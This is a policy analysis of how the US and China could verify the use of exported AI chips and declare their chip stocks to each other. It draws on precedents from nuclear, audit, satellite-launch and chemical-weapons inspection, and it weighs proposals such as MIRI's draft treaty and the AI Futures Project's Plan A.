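**Workload categories.** In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that leading AI companies report how they divide their computing among AI research, safety research and serving outside customers, and that independent auditors check the reports. Those categories suit his aim of slowing AI development, but they wouldn't work well in a chip licence, because whether work counts as "safety research" depends on its purpose almost as much as whether it counts as "military research" does.

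A licence could divide chip use into categories that inspectors can measure: serving an approved model, training below the cap, other computing, and being idle or under repair. The company would report the hours its chips spent in each category. A site with 1,000 chips has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month, and the reported hours would have to add up to that total.

Competitors could learn from the totals how much a company trains, so only BIS and MOFCOM should receive them. Rounding each share to the nearest 5% would protect the company further, but it could hide up to 18,000 chip-hours in a category, enough to train Segment Anything about three times. Submitting the company's models to BIS for approval would reveal what the scheme is meant to protect. The company could submit hashes instead, and the audit room could run agreed tests on each model before adding it to the approved list.

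Both governments would have to be able to examine every recording device, splitter, sensor and audit-room computer. Each side could supply several identical copies of its equipment and let the other choose at random which to install and which to take apart. The United States should therefore use only parts it is willing to show Chinese engineers. The company would have to disclose every cable that leaves the hall and let inspectors search for hidden transmitters, though it could cover equipment not connected to the licensed chips.

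The audit room should probably be in China, at least for licensed H200s. Sending job data to a neutral country could need approval under China's Data Security Law, and Beijing would be reluctant to let the data leave at all. But Chinese police could seize a room in China if relations broke down, so its computers should hold data only during an audit. Both sides should watch technicians wipe or destroy the storage afterwards.

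**The number of bits an inspector may take away.** If the audit room reported a match or mismatch for each of 3,000 samples, BIS would receive 3,000 bits, or less than 400 bytes. If it reported only the number of mismatches, 12 bits would be enough. A trillion-parameter model takes up about 8 trillion bits, so neither report could contain a useful part of it.

A single bit can reveal a great deal if BIS chooses the question, so a limit on bits isn't enough by itself. For example, "Does any customer at this site work on submarines?" has a one-bit answer. Both governments should therefore approve every test before it runs, and a random draw that neither controls should pick the samples. They also need a limit on equipment failures because, as Cankaya's draft points out, each deliberate fault can send the inspector one bit. The draft proposes an agreed number of faults beyond which the other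 side may investigate.

The terms should also specify what happens after a mismatch. The job could first be repeated on the other side's computers in the audit room, to rule out a fault. If the mismatch remained, BIS would learn the time and category of the job, and the company would have a few days to explain it. An American specialist would see part of the job only if the explanation failed, and only in the audit room with a MOFCOM official present. Beijing could refuse this step if the job involved a state secret, but BIS could then count the job's chip-hours as undeclared use.

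## Terms on which China has accepted foreign inspection in other fields

There is some precedent for foreign inspectors in a Chinese data centre. Since the 1980s, China has agreed to let foreigners visit its reactors, read its accountants' files, guard satellites at its launch sites and inspect its chemical plants. The negotiators did not have AI chips in mind, so nearly all the comparisons with chips below are inferences.

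### Nuclear visits under the 1985 agreement

American companies can't export reactors or nuclear fuel to a country that has no nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. China signed one in July 1985. Under Article 8 of the *Agreement Between the United States and China for Cooperation*, the two governments would work out "mutually acceptable arrangements for exchanges of information and visits". The article did not require formal safeguards because both countries already had nuclear weapons. Congress's auditors found "vague and unclear language" in the agreement but no reason to reject it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-China Nuclear Pact Flawed but Acceptable, GAO Reports* (1985).

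The governments settled the details in a memorandum that they initialled in June 1987. Its full text appears in the Department of Energy's *Proposed Subsequent Arrangement Concerning Reciprocal Arrangements for Exchanges of Information and Visits* (1998). The main terms were:

- The receiving government confirms within 30 days that the goods have arrived.
- On request, it reports the quantity and composition of the nuclear material, where it keeps or uses each item, and how much heat a reactor generates.
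- The supplier's staff may visit each reactor once a year, during refuelling if there is any, and everything else at least every two years.
- Either side can ask for extra visits in special circumstances, but both must agree to them.
- Both sides keep the information confidential and settle discrepancies through diplomats.

This wording let Beijing accept checks without appearing to submit to inspection. Each government invites the other's staff to observe the equipment and "share technical experience", and the preamble refers to sovereignty and non-interference. Washington could offer the same language for chips while conceding little. Article 2 of the 1985 agreement would also be useful, because both governments recognise there that a country can't use its own laws as an excuse for breaking a treaty. If a binding chip agreement had a similar clause, Beijing could not cite its data and secrecy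 laws to refuse what it had promised.

The ban on military use covered only what the two countries supplied to each other and what they produced with it, so it did not apply to China's weapons programme. A chip agreement could exempt Huawei's chips in the same way.

The agreement took almost 13 years to come into effect. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, Congress first demanded that the president certify several points about China's nuclear conduct, then suspended cooperation after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989. President Clinton signed the certifications in January 1998, and the agreement took effect that March.

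The Energy Department defended the light checks by arguing that China had little to gain from cheating. China already had its own plants for making weapons material, and it would lose all American nuclear trade if the United States caught it. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the transparency requirement was low. It would be higher for chips, because a Chinese military laboratory could gain a lot from H200s. Annual visits also work better for reactors because, unlike chips, they can't easily be moved between visits.

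The 2015 renewal was stricter. It put the nuclear material that each country receives from the other under the inspection agreements both have with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. China still chooses which of its sites the IAEA may inspect. If those inspections stop, the Department of State's *Agreement Between the United States of America and China* (2015) lets each government send its own people to inspect equipment, take measurements and install devices. The host can reject individual inspectors on reasonable grounds and have its own officials accompany the others. These terms would suit chips well, but they built on agreements that both governments already had with the IAEA, and AI has no equivalent agency.

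Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, rates the feasibility of itemised inventories of AI hardware as low, because an international body would need the power to demand them. But the 1987 memorandum provided for two governments to exchange inventories directly, at least for goods they had sold each other.

China gained access to American reactor technology, and the United States gained exports. *Testimony of Assistant Secretary Thomas M. Countryman* (2015) cites an estimate by the American reactor maker Westinghouse that China's next six reactors would be worth $25 billion, including up to $2.5 billion in American exports.

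The renewed agreement runs until 2045, but the trade it was meant to support has shrunk. In 2018 Washington restricted nuclear exports because it feared that China was diverting technology to military use, according to NEI's *DOE Announces Restrictions on Commercial Nuclear Trade with China*. Marine Link's *US Suspends Licenses to Ship Nuclear Plant Components to China* (2025) reported that Washington also suspended licences for nuclear power-plant parts in June 2025, during the trade war. By then China had replaced much of the imported technology. The American Nuclear Society's *Comments on U.S. nuclear export controls on China* (2025) relays a Chinese researcher's view that American curbs on chips "have real teeth" while those on nuclear power don't. The chip curbs could also lose their effect as Huawei's chips improve.

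Under both versions of the agreement, the ban on military use of delivered goods and the terms for checking it continue after the agreement ends, for as long as the goods remain in the country. A chip agreement would need the same provision, since either government could stop the sales at any time.

### Opening accountants' files

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms, including foreign ones, that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. It works in more than 50 jurisdictions, but for over a decade Chinese authorities obstructed its inspections in mainland China and Hong Kong. They argued that audit files could contain state secrets, and under a 2009 rule, inspections were to rely mainly on Chinese regulators.

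In 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. If the PCAOB found for three years in a row that China was blocking inspections, American markets would have to stop trading the shares of companies that used the affected auditors. The PCAOB made its first such finding in 2021. In August 2022 it signed a protocol with China's securities regulator and finance ministry, and the PCAOB's fact sheet lists three main terms:

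- The PCAOB alone chooses which firms and audits to inspect, without consulting Chinese authorities.
- Inspectors see complete audit files and can keep the information they need.
- Inspectors can interview anyone who worked on the audits.

China's securities regulator described the same deal differently, saying the Americans would receive files through Chinese regulators and interview staff with Chinese officials taking part. Both descriptions can be true, since the PCAOB could choose freely and see everything while Chinese officials delivered the files and took part in the interviews. The two sides also agreed on special handling for some sensitive information, such as personal data, which inspectors could view but not take away. That April, Beijing had already proposed dropping the 2009 rule, so a secrecy rule need not be a permanent obstacle.

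The first inspections took place in Hong Kong, not on the mainland. Thirty PCAOB staff spent nine weeks there examining audits of eight companies, including state-owned ones and others in sensitive industries, according to the National Law Review's *PCAOB Confirms Complete Access to Inspect and Investigate Chinese Auditing Firms*. The chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, confirmed in a statement reproduced by CCH that inspectors had seen unredacted files. The PCAOB then withdrew its findings against China. According to Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces ‘complete access’ to audit papers of Chinese firms*, the PCAOB said the access was possible only because of the leverage Congress had created.

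The inspectors found serious faults in seven of the eight audits. This is good evidence that the access was real, because someone cleaning up the files beforehand would probably have removed such obvious problems. PCAOB's *All International Updates* records $7.9 million in fines on three Chinese firms and four individuals in November 2023. In July 2025 the PCAOB permanently barred a Hong Kong firm, partly over its audits of Luckin Coffee, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025).

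Some sensitive companies left the US stock market before inspections began. Two weeks before the protocol, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would withdraw from the New York Stock Exchange. Withdrawing kept their later audits away from American inspectors, though the companies did not say they were protecting secrets. A Chinese cloud company could similarly move its military customers to Huawei chips before an inspection, and the US government would also welcome that move.

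The protocol was still working in October 2026, although American officials had doubts about it. In February, the Securities and Exchange Commission's chair, Paul Atkins, said new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the deal (Roland, 2026, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*). In October, the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China, where he watched an inspection in Shanghai and met senior regulators (China Economic Review, 2026, *US top auditor visits China for inspections*). Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) called it the first visit to the mainland by a head of the PCAOB and said full access remained the key to cooperation.

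China's acceptance of American audit inspections is the most encouraging precedent for chips. Beijing let American officials choose what to inspect at private audit firms and see information it had long treated as potentially secret. The penalty for obstruction was also well designed. Chinese companies that had done nothing wrong would have lost their American listings if Beijing blocked inspectors for three years in a row, which Congress shortened to two in December 2022. Because the penalty was in a statute, trade negotiators could not easily bargain it away. Congress could pass a similar law for chips that stopped all new export licences after repeated obstruction.

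A threat to cut off chips would be weaker than the threat to delist Chinese companies was, because Beijing wanted those companies to keep their American investors but is itself limiting imports of H200s. Audit files are also easier to inspect than chips. They describe finished work, a few accounting firms hold the files of hundreds of companies, and staff can take copies to Hong Kong. Chips have to stay in their data centres and keep running.

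### Guarding American satellites at Chinese launch sites

In the late 1980s China began selling launches on its Long March rockets to foreign satellite owners. Many commercial satellites were American-built, and the US government feared that Chinese engineers would study them before launch. Under a December 1988 agreement, Americans controlled access to the satellites around the clock at Chinese launch centres, and the US government could monitor the work. China had to let foreigners decide who entered rooms at sites run by its own military, and in return it gained paying customers and a place in the launch market.

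These monitors protected American secrets in China, so the Chinese government disclosed little about its own technology. But the arrangement resembles parts of a chip check, such as guarding a sealed recording device or an audit room.

US monitoring of satellite launches in China failed several times in the 1990s. The Pentagon sent no monitors to three launches in the mid-1990s, when the Commerce Department was taking over the licensing of commercial satellites. The satellite companies hired private guards, and a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported in 1999 that some had slept on duty. A company that wants its satellite launched on time has little reason to hire strict guards, much as a chip seller has little reason to investigate a good customer.

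In February 1996 a Long March rocket carrying the Intelsat 708 satellite crashed seconds after lift-off from Xichang. Chinese authorities kept the Americans away from the wreckage for about five hours, and the Americans never recovered two encryption boards. The explosion may have destroyed them, but nobody could confirm it. An agreement on chips should therefore specify who controls a data hall after a fire or a power failure, because normal access stops then and the operator has an excuse to remove equipment.

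The most damaging leak happened away from the guards, when the satellite's maker, Loral, led a review of the crash and sent its findings to the Chinese side without a licence. A 1997 Pentagon assessment concluded that this had harmed American security. Another satellite maker, Hughes, had shared information after a failed launch in 1995. Loral settled for $20 million in 2002, and Hughes and Boeing settled for $32 million in 2003. Similarly, monitors at a data centre could account for every H200 but miss a supplier's engineer explaining by phone how to link thousands of them together.

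In 1998 Congress moved satellite licensing back to the State Department and required Pentagon monitors at launches in China, at the exporters' expense. Launches of American-built satellites there ended the following year. BIS could likewise require exporters to pay for chip inspections. But a satellite spends only a few weeks at a launch site before it leaves China for good, while a chip may stay for years. Guarding one audit room is more realistic than posting permanent American guards at every data centre, which would be expensive and which Beijing would almost certainly refuse.

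### Managed access at chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention has bound both China and the United States since it took effect in April 1997. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons check declared plants, many of them privately owned. Membership lets China trade in chemicals that the treaty restricts for non-members, and the treaty obliges Japan to destroy the chemical weapons its army abandoned in China during the Second World War.

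Chinese officials had reason to be wary of inspections based on American suspicions. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, of carrying chemical-weapon ingredients to Iran. China agreed to a search in a Saudi port, where American experts advised the Saudi inspectors. The inspectors found none of the chemicals, but the United States declined to apologise. A chip agreement could require BIS to clear a company publicly when a check finds nothing wrong.

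The treaty also lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of a site it suspects. The host must admit the inspectors but can use managed access to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Each of the treaty's measures could have an equivalent in a data centre:

| Measure in the treaty | Possible equivalent for chips |
|---|---|
| Remove sensitive papers | Put away customer lists and network diagrams |
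| Cover displays and equipment | Screen off servers that the licence doesn't cover |
| Log off computers | Blank the operators' screens |
| Test samples only for listed chemicals | Report only whether a serial number or job matches |
| Let inspectors pick a set share of buildings at random | Let inspectors pick a set share of halls |
| Admit only certain inspectors to the most sensitive areas | Admit one agreed specialist to a sensitive hall |

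A host that covers something during managed access must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it isn't hiding a violation. Without this duty, a host could use managed access to keep inspectors out of a hall. At a data centre, the operator could let the inspector choose one server behind a screen and then uncover only that server's chip labels.

The treaty's timetable would be far too slow for chips. Inspectors may wait up to 108 hours after reaching the country before they can enter a challenged site. Chemical equipment is hard to move and leaves traces, but an operator could remove several truckloads of servers in that time. The treaty partly addresses this by requiring the host to record vehicles leaving the site while inspectors wait, and then letting the inspectors monitor the exits themselves.

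In the treaty's first 25 years, no member requested a challenge inspection, so no one had tried the full procedure on a suspected violator. Governments may have feared retaliation, or the embarrassment of finding nothing. The evidence that inspections work comes from routine visits, which don't require an accusation. BIS could similarly make most of its visits routine.

The treaty limits routine visits to a country's ordinary chemical plants to three a year plus 5% of the number of declared sites, with a maximum of 20. Any country with at least 340 sites reaches the maximum. If a chip agreement used the same maximum, BIS could make one visit a year to most of the roughly two dozen Chinese companies that can reportedly buy or handle H200s, but it could not visit every building of the largest buyers.

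The United States has also hosted foreign inspectors. BIS escorts Chemical Weapons Convention inspectors at private American plants. Those inspections began only in 2000, three years after the treaty took effect, because Congress and the Commerce Department were slow to make the necessary rules. Congress also required samples taken in the United States to stay there for analysis. Beijing could cite that rule if Washington objected to keeping an audit room's data in China.

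### The 2015 pledge against cyber theft

In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi promised that their governments would not hack to steal trade secrets for their companies' commercial advantage. The US Justice Department alleged that such theft had already occurred in the nuclear trade, when Chinese hackers broke into Westinghouse while it was negotiating a legal transfer of reactor technology, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026).

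The two governments created a regular dialogue and a way to request help with investigations, but neither gained a right to inspect the other's computers. In 2016 the security company FireEye reported far fewer Chinese intrusions into companies' networks, but it traced the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. By late 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, was publicly accusing China of breaking the pledge. China denied this, and the two governments had no agreed way to settle the question.

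Kimmel, a former US diplomat, calls the pledge short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge "intent". Both governments still allowed themselves to hack for ordinary spying, so a stolen file broke the pledge only if the thieves meant to help a company. A ban on military use of H200s has the same weakness, though BIS can at least count chips without judging intent.

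## Proposed US–China agreements on declaring and inspecting chips

The checks described so far start from an American licence, so they miss smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and all chips in American data centres. To count those, both governments would have to declare what chips they have. Neither has proposed doing so, but several groups of researchers have. The two fullest proposals are aimed less at controlling chip sales than at delaying the development of AI far more capable than people. They cover chip declarations because governments can't enforce a limit on training AI without knowing where the chips are.

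### How a two-way count would work

The process would go roughly like this:

1. Each government lists its AI chips, and the sites that hold them, on an agreed date.
2. Officials compare the totals with independent records, such as the output of chip factories, deliveries of memory, sales and customs data.
3. Inspectors visit some of the declared sites, and any undeclared site where one government suspects the other of keeping chips.
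4. A joint body hears the explanation for any gap and decides whether to accept it.

Comparing declarations with other records matters because inspectors can confirm that a declared chip exists, but not that there are no undeclared ones. Harack and colleagues list proving a negative among the main difficulties of verifying AI agreements.

The records are fairly good for new chips, because few companies make them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips. Two or three companies dominate the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. Memory deliveries can be checked against chip shipments. An H200 uses six stacks of this memory, so if memory makers delivered 12 million stacks for H200s, Nvidia can't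 have shipped more than 2 million of them.

Nearly all of these records belong to companies in the United States, Taiwan and South Korea. Beijing would want more than the companies' assurances, but sending Chinese inspectors to TSMC would raise the question of Taiwan's status. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear inspections in Taiwan, which isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. Some chips also have no sales records because the companies that design them keep them for their own use. Google, for example, puts many of the AI chips it designs into its own data centres.

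### What an error of a few per cent can hide

Suppose the records suggest that China has 2 million H100-equivalents, give or take 3%. China declares 1.94 million, and inspectors find every one of them. The other 60,000 could be a mistake in the records or a secret cluster. At 40% of their top speed, 60,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about five days.

The United States has many more chips, so the same percentage would hide more there. In this table both totals are invented:

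| Chips in the country | 1% error | 3% error | 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 20,000 | 60,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 million | 100,000 | 300,000 | 500,000 |

Beijing would therefore have good reason to reject a rule that allowed both countries the same percentage of unexplained chips.

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb. A 1% error in measuring a year's output could hide the loss of about 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs.

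The figure of 2 million isn't far from Epoch AI's estimates for China, but the real error would be much larger than 3%. Epoch's range for smuggled chips alone is more than a million H100-equivalents wide. Records from chip factories wouldn't narrow that range much, because they show that a chip exists but not which country it ended up in.

Intelligence agencies could find some of what the records miss. Scher and colleagues think that sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and that agencies can probably find sites with around 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. A government could hide 60,000 undeclared chips more easily in seven buildings than in one, although training a single model across seven buildings is harder.

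### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that considers superhuman AI a threat to human survival. Their draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit that some models released by 2025 had exceeded. To enforce the ban, governments would register every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

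The memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes. An H200 has 141 gigabytes, so ten would exceed the limit, and a company with two standard eight-chip H200 servers in one building would have to register them. The authors chose a threshold of 16 H100s because that many would need about two years to reach the training limit. They expect clusters this small to be hard to find.

The main terms on chips are:

- Within 120 days, each country moves its registrable clusters to declared sites. It submits a register of their location, type, quantity, network links and, where available, serial numbers, and updates it at least every 90 days.
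- Owners give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and a joint technical body has to approve the move.
- Broken chips stay on the register until someone destroys them under supervision.
- The declared sites accept continuous monitoring, which may include resident inspectors, cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared jobs.
- Monitors follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. If they can't monitor a factory, it has to stop making AI chips.
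- After approval of a challenge inspection, inspectors can enter the suspected site within 24 hours. Until then, officials can search people and vehicles that leave.

These terms would fix several weaknesses in the current checks. The rule on broken chips would rule out breakage as an innocent explanation for missing chips, and the search at the exits would make it harder to truck servers away before a visit.

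The weakest part of the MIRI draft is how the two governments would make decisions. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, which acts only by consensus and has to approve every challenge inspection. Either government could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention is much tougher, because its executive council can stop a challenge inspection only by a three-quarters vote. Under the MIRI draft, each council member could also veto decisions of the technical body, including an order to switch off chips that inspectors can't check, so those chips would keep running if the two governments disagreed.

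Scher and colleagues also see an advantage in declarations leaving data centres exposed to attack, because other countries could disable the chips if the owner broke the agreement. Their draft would let the council order chips to be shut down remotely. China could formally veto such an order, but the H20 dispute suggests that Beijing would doubt whether American chips responded only to joint commands.

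### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a small American research group that forecasts AI, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029. AI companies then publish all their research, dozens of them catch up with the leaders, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. The group recommends this scenario, which it calls "Plan A", but says it isn't its best guess about what will happen.

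According to the summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the two governments would track 98.5% of chips through audited data centres called "whitesites". Developing the verification technology would take one to two years. The plan assumes that computing nobody can track will remain impractical for about ten years.

Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, which is a good objection to setting the target as a percentage. If China had 2 million H100-equivalents, 1.5% would be 30,000, but if its stock grew tenfold, the same share would be 300,000.

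The reply is that a secret project with few chips would be slow. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026), a follow-up by one of the authors, estimates that a tenfold cut in computing power would make a rapid, self-reinforcing acceleration of AI progress about six times slower. If the same relationship held for larger cuts, a project with 1.5% of the computing power would be about 26 times slower. But the deal would also slow the open projects, so a slow secret one could still overtake them. Larsen says members of the team had different intuitions about secret projects and remain quite uncertain.

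Larsen also relays an objection from Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of rapid AI progress. Plan A lets countries keep building up chips while restricting what they do with them. If the deal collapsed, they could quickly use them all for the forbidden research. Larsen accepts that limiting the chips themselves would be easier to enforce. Without such a limit, each per cent of error would also hide more chips as the total grew.

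Plan A's transparency terms would reduce what inspectors could steal. If companies had already published their research, an inspector who worked out a training method from the cabling would learn little. Model weights would still need protection. Washington would give up a lot under these terms, since the companies with the most to publish are mostly American.

Under the plan, each side would also be able to destroy the other's computing power, as a deterrent. Each government would therefore have to know where the other's data centres are. Neither military seems likely to agree to this as part of a chip sale.

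The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A explains in detail how to make computing visible to governments but has no decision procedures. The MIRI draft has such procedures, but they often end in a veto. If inspectors found 500 chips missing and Beijing said they had broken, neither proposal would guarantee a ruling.

Some critics also worry that the plan would put ordinary computers under surveillance. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the plan mainly covers specialised chips such as the H100, which the essay prices at $40,000. Combining hundreds of weaker chips to replace one H100 would be slow and expensive. This is a fair answer for laptops and phones, but a limit as low as MIRI's would apply to universities and small companies.

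### Narrower proposals

Scher and colleagues see their treaty as a final goal and describe stages that lead up to it. In one variant, countries would declare sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. Scher and colleagues warn that this schedule would give governments more time to hide the smaller sites.

An agreement that covered only sites with at least 10,000 chips might be worthwhile in itself. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) separates methods that a country can use alone, such as satellites, from those that require access to the other country's sites or changes to its hardware. A count of the largest sites could rely mostly on the first kind. The 1963 nuclear test ban followed the same logic. It left out underground tests, which, as War on the Rocks notes, needed intrusive verification.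 The superpowers therefore kept testing underground. Similarly, a 10,000-chip threshold would miss a military laboratory with 2,000 chips.

A register of licensed exports would be narrower still. CSET has proposed that a single organisation track chips through each resale, and the register could serve both governments if MOFCOM received the same information as BIS. China would have to declare only chips that the US had already approved for export, and the US wouldn't have to open any of its own sites to inspection. But the register would cover only about 40,000 H200s on the Chinese mainland, perhaps 2% of the country's AI computing power.

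Companies could also begin without a treaty. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each AI company keep a database of all the computing it uses, listing the hours, chips and type of work for each job, and publish audited totals. Dean and Larsen, who also worked on Plan A, think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. At a company with a million chips, 6% would equal the full-time work of 60,000 chips. Such audits would be useful preparation for inspections, since American companies would already have accurate records.

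Chinese scholars have joined this research. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues, including Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong, discuss verification through oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure. They say that the methods vary in maturity, and that arrangements acceptable to both countries need more research, testing and talks with the authorities. They also want the two countries to develop methods that both trust. The paper is much more cautious than a draft treaty, but scholars who have to work with Chinese officials may find it easier to defend.

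### Declaring smuggled and Chinese-made chips

A full declaration by China would include chips that it isn't supposed to have under American law. In *Covert Compute*, a report for the American research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, trade data and company data to identify likely routes into China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Beijing would therefore name universities as well as obscure traders, and the United States could put them on the Entity List.

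Serial numbers would reveal even more, because Nvidia could probably match each one to its first buyer, and investigators could then trace the chip's route. A government that still wants restricted chips has no reason to expose how they reach the country.

The MIRI draft calls for serial numbers "or other unique identifiers", which suggests that inspectors could cover a chip's original number and attach a numbered tag that would show any tampering. They could then count the chip and recognise it later without learning where it came from.

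China could also keep most locations secret until an inspection. It would write an entry for each site, listing the address and number of chips, and give Washington only a hash of each entry. Each entry would include a long random number so that nobody could guess its contents from the hash. Washington would pick 20 hashes at random, China would reveal those entries, and inspectors would visit the sites. The hashes would stop China from altering the other entries. If American satellites spotted a suspicious building, China would have to produce the entry for it or admit that there wasn't one.

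Washington would still have to promise not to punish the owners of declared chips. Congress would probably object, with some justification, that this rewarded smuggling. But Washington could limit the amnesty to chips already in China on a fixed date. Any untagged, unlicensed H200 that an inspector found later would count as a violation. Washington would give up the chance to punish past smuggling, which it has done with limited success, but could recognise new smuggling more easily.

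China would also have to declare the output of its own chipmakers. The CAIS Action Fund, an American campaign group that supports tighter controls, says that Huawei can produce only 200,000 AI chips a year, against estimated Chinese demand of 1.8 million for Nvidia's H20. If an inspection confirmed output that low, Washington would know how badly China needed American chips and could demand more for them. If the true output were much higher, Beijing might be glad to reveal it.

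The MIRI draft would monitor chip production starting with the manufacture of processors and memory. If a Chinese factory made 100,000 processors and only 40,000 worked, inspectors inside the plant would learn the failure rate, which would show American officials where new export controls might do the most damage. If inspectors instead counted finished chips leaving the final assembly plant, they would learn only that there were 40,000 working processors.

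The 1987 missile treaty offers a precedent for monitoring chip factories without going inside. Scher and colleagues describe how inspectors watched the exits of former missile plants and could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. Searches for chips would have to be more thorough because chips are much smaller than missiles, but the factory could keep its manufacturing methods secret.

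BIS would also have to withdraw its warning about Huawei's Ascend chips, or each one on China's list could be evidence against its owner.

### Opening American data centres

The United States would disclose more chips and sites than China, and many of those sites hold the weights of valuable models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information and that their plan would give up the American lead in AI.

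Counting chips requires much less access than the full scheme. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing security cameras, mainly to make sure declared chips don't leave. The inspectors wouldn't need to connect anything to a server. The cameras could point at the doors instead of the racks, and American engineers could take sample cameras apart before installation.

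Under the MIRI draft, large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, but the owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into bigger centres and use them remotely. The draft suggests that the US government could use its power to take private property for public purposes, with compensation. A start-up with three servers in its office would probably consider this a heavy burden for a treaty about superintelligence.

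Military and intelligence sites would need different terms. The draft allows more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visits at sensitive sites, but raises the concern that unequal rules could look unfair. Both governments would be tempted to call many sites sensitive, so they would need to limit the number of exempt chips. A limit of 5% of each country's chips would exempt 500,000 in a country with 10 million and 100,000 in a country with 2 million. A fixed number, such as 50,000 each, would be easier to defend as reciprocal, although the United States would have to fit a larger military and intelligence system within it.

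The exempt chips would weaken the comparison of totals unless both governments at least declared how many there were. That number is also sensitive, but disclosing it would reveal much less than allowing a visit.

### Choosing the inspectors

American officers, Chinese officers and neutral experts would see much the same things in a data hall, but who received the information afterwards would depend on which of them inspected it.

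| Inspectors | What they would learn | Who would receive it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers of the rival government | Chip counts, layout, cabling, security and staff | The rival government, including its intelligence agencies | The host would cover or close as much as it could |
| A joint US–Chinese body | The same, plus both countries' registers | Both governments, unless the rules limit its reports | Either government could block a finding |
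| A neutral organisation | The same, plus both countries' registers | Only its own staff, if it reports just the result | Spies could target it, and both governments would have to trust it |

The MIRI draft includes a joint technical body that must pass everything it receives or produces to both governments, unfiltered. Chinese officials would therefore see all the information the body holds on American data centres. The draft's rationale is that neither government would rely on someone else's judgement about a threat to its survival. A mistake would be less dangerous under an agreement about chip sales, so the governments could let the body filter what it shares.

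A neutral organisation could hold both registers and tell the governments only whether each inspected site matched its entry. It would have to protect the information very well. Scher and colleagues point out that IAEA staff have a duty of confidentiality and face criminal penalties for leaks. But the CIA infiltrated the inspection teams in Iraq, which shows that a neutral organisation can still be infiltrated. The organisation might also struggle to find enough people who understand AI servers and whom both governments consider neutral.

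The best arrangement is probably a mixture of neutral staff and officers from the other government. The neutral staff would keep the registers and make routine counts, which are simple and reveal little. If a site failed a check and the owner couldn't explain why, the officers would visit it, because their own government would be most likely to believe them. The MIRI draft requires both the inspected country and the one that asked for the inspection to approve the inspectors. The two countries should agree on a list of names in advance, so that the host can't use the approval process to delay an inspection.

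### Whether either government would agree

Former officials doubt that talks could get this far. For ChinaTalk, the former diplomat Kimmel asked two groups to rate twelve possible topics for an AI dialogue. The first group was seven former US officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China, and the second was six people involved in unofficial talks or AI safety work. The former officials gave a better than 50% chance of meaningful progress to only two topics, nuclear risk and using new AI models to fix security flaws in open-source software. The second group was more optimistic about nearly every topic.

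Kimmel knew or was referred to all thirteen people, so they can't represent American expert opinion, and none of them spoke for the Chinese government. The difference between the two groups is still informative, because those who had negotiated with Chinese officials were more pessimistic. Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable.

Kimmel argues that Beijing may see a plan like Plan A as a covert way to contain China. China seems to be trying to catch up with the American nuclear arsenal before it negotiates limits, and Kimmel expects it to treat AI the same way. Kimmel would also keep export controls in the economic talks, where the two governments already discuss them. Separating the talks this way would keep a dispute over the H200 chip from wrecking negotiations on biological weapons, but it would leave chip verification to trade negotiators.

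The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, recommends "AI safety in parallel". Each country would improve its own safety work, and the two would share limited information about new threats and ways to detect and reduce dangerous abilities in AI models. Neither would have to count the other's chips. This could begin much sooner than an inspection system, but Washington wouldn't learn from it where any H200 chips were.

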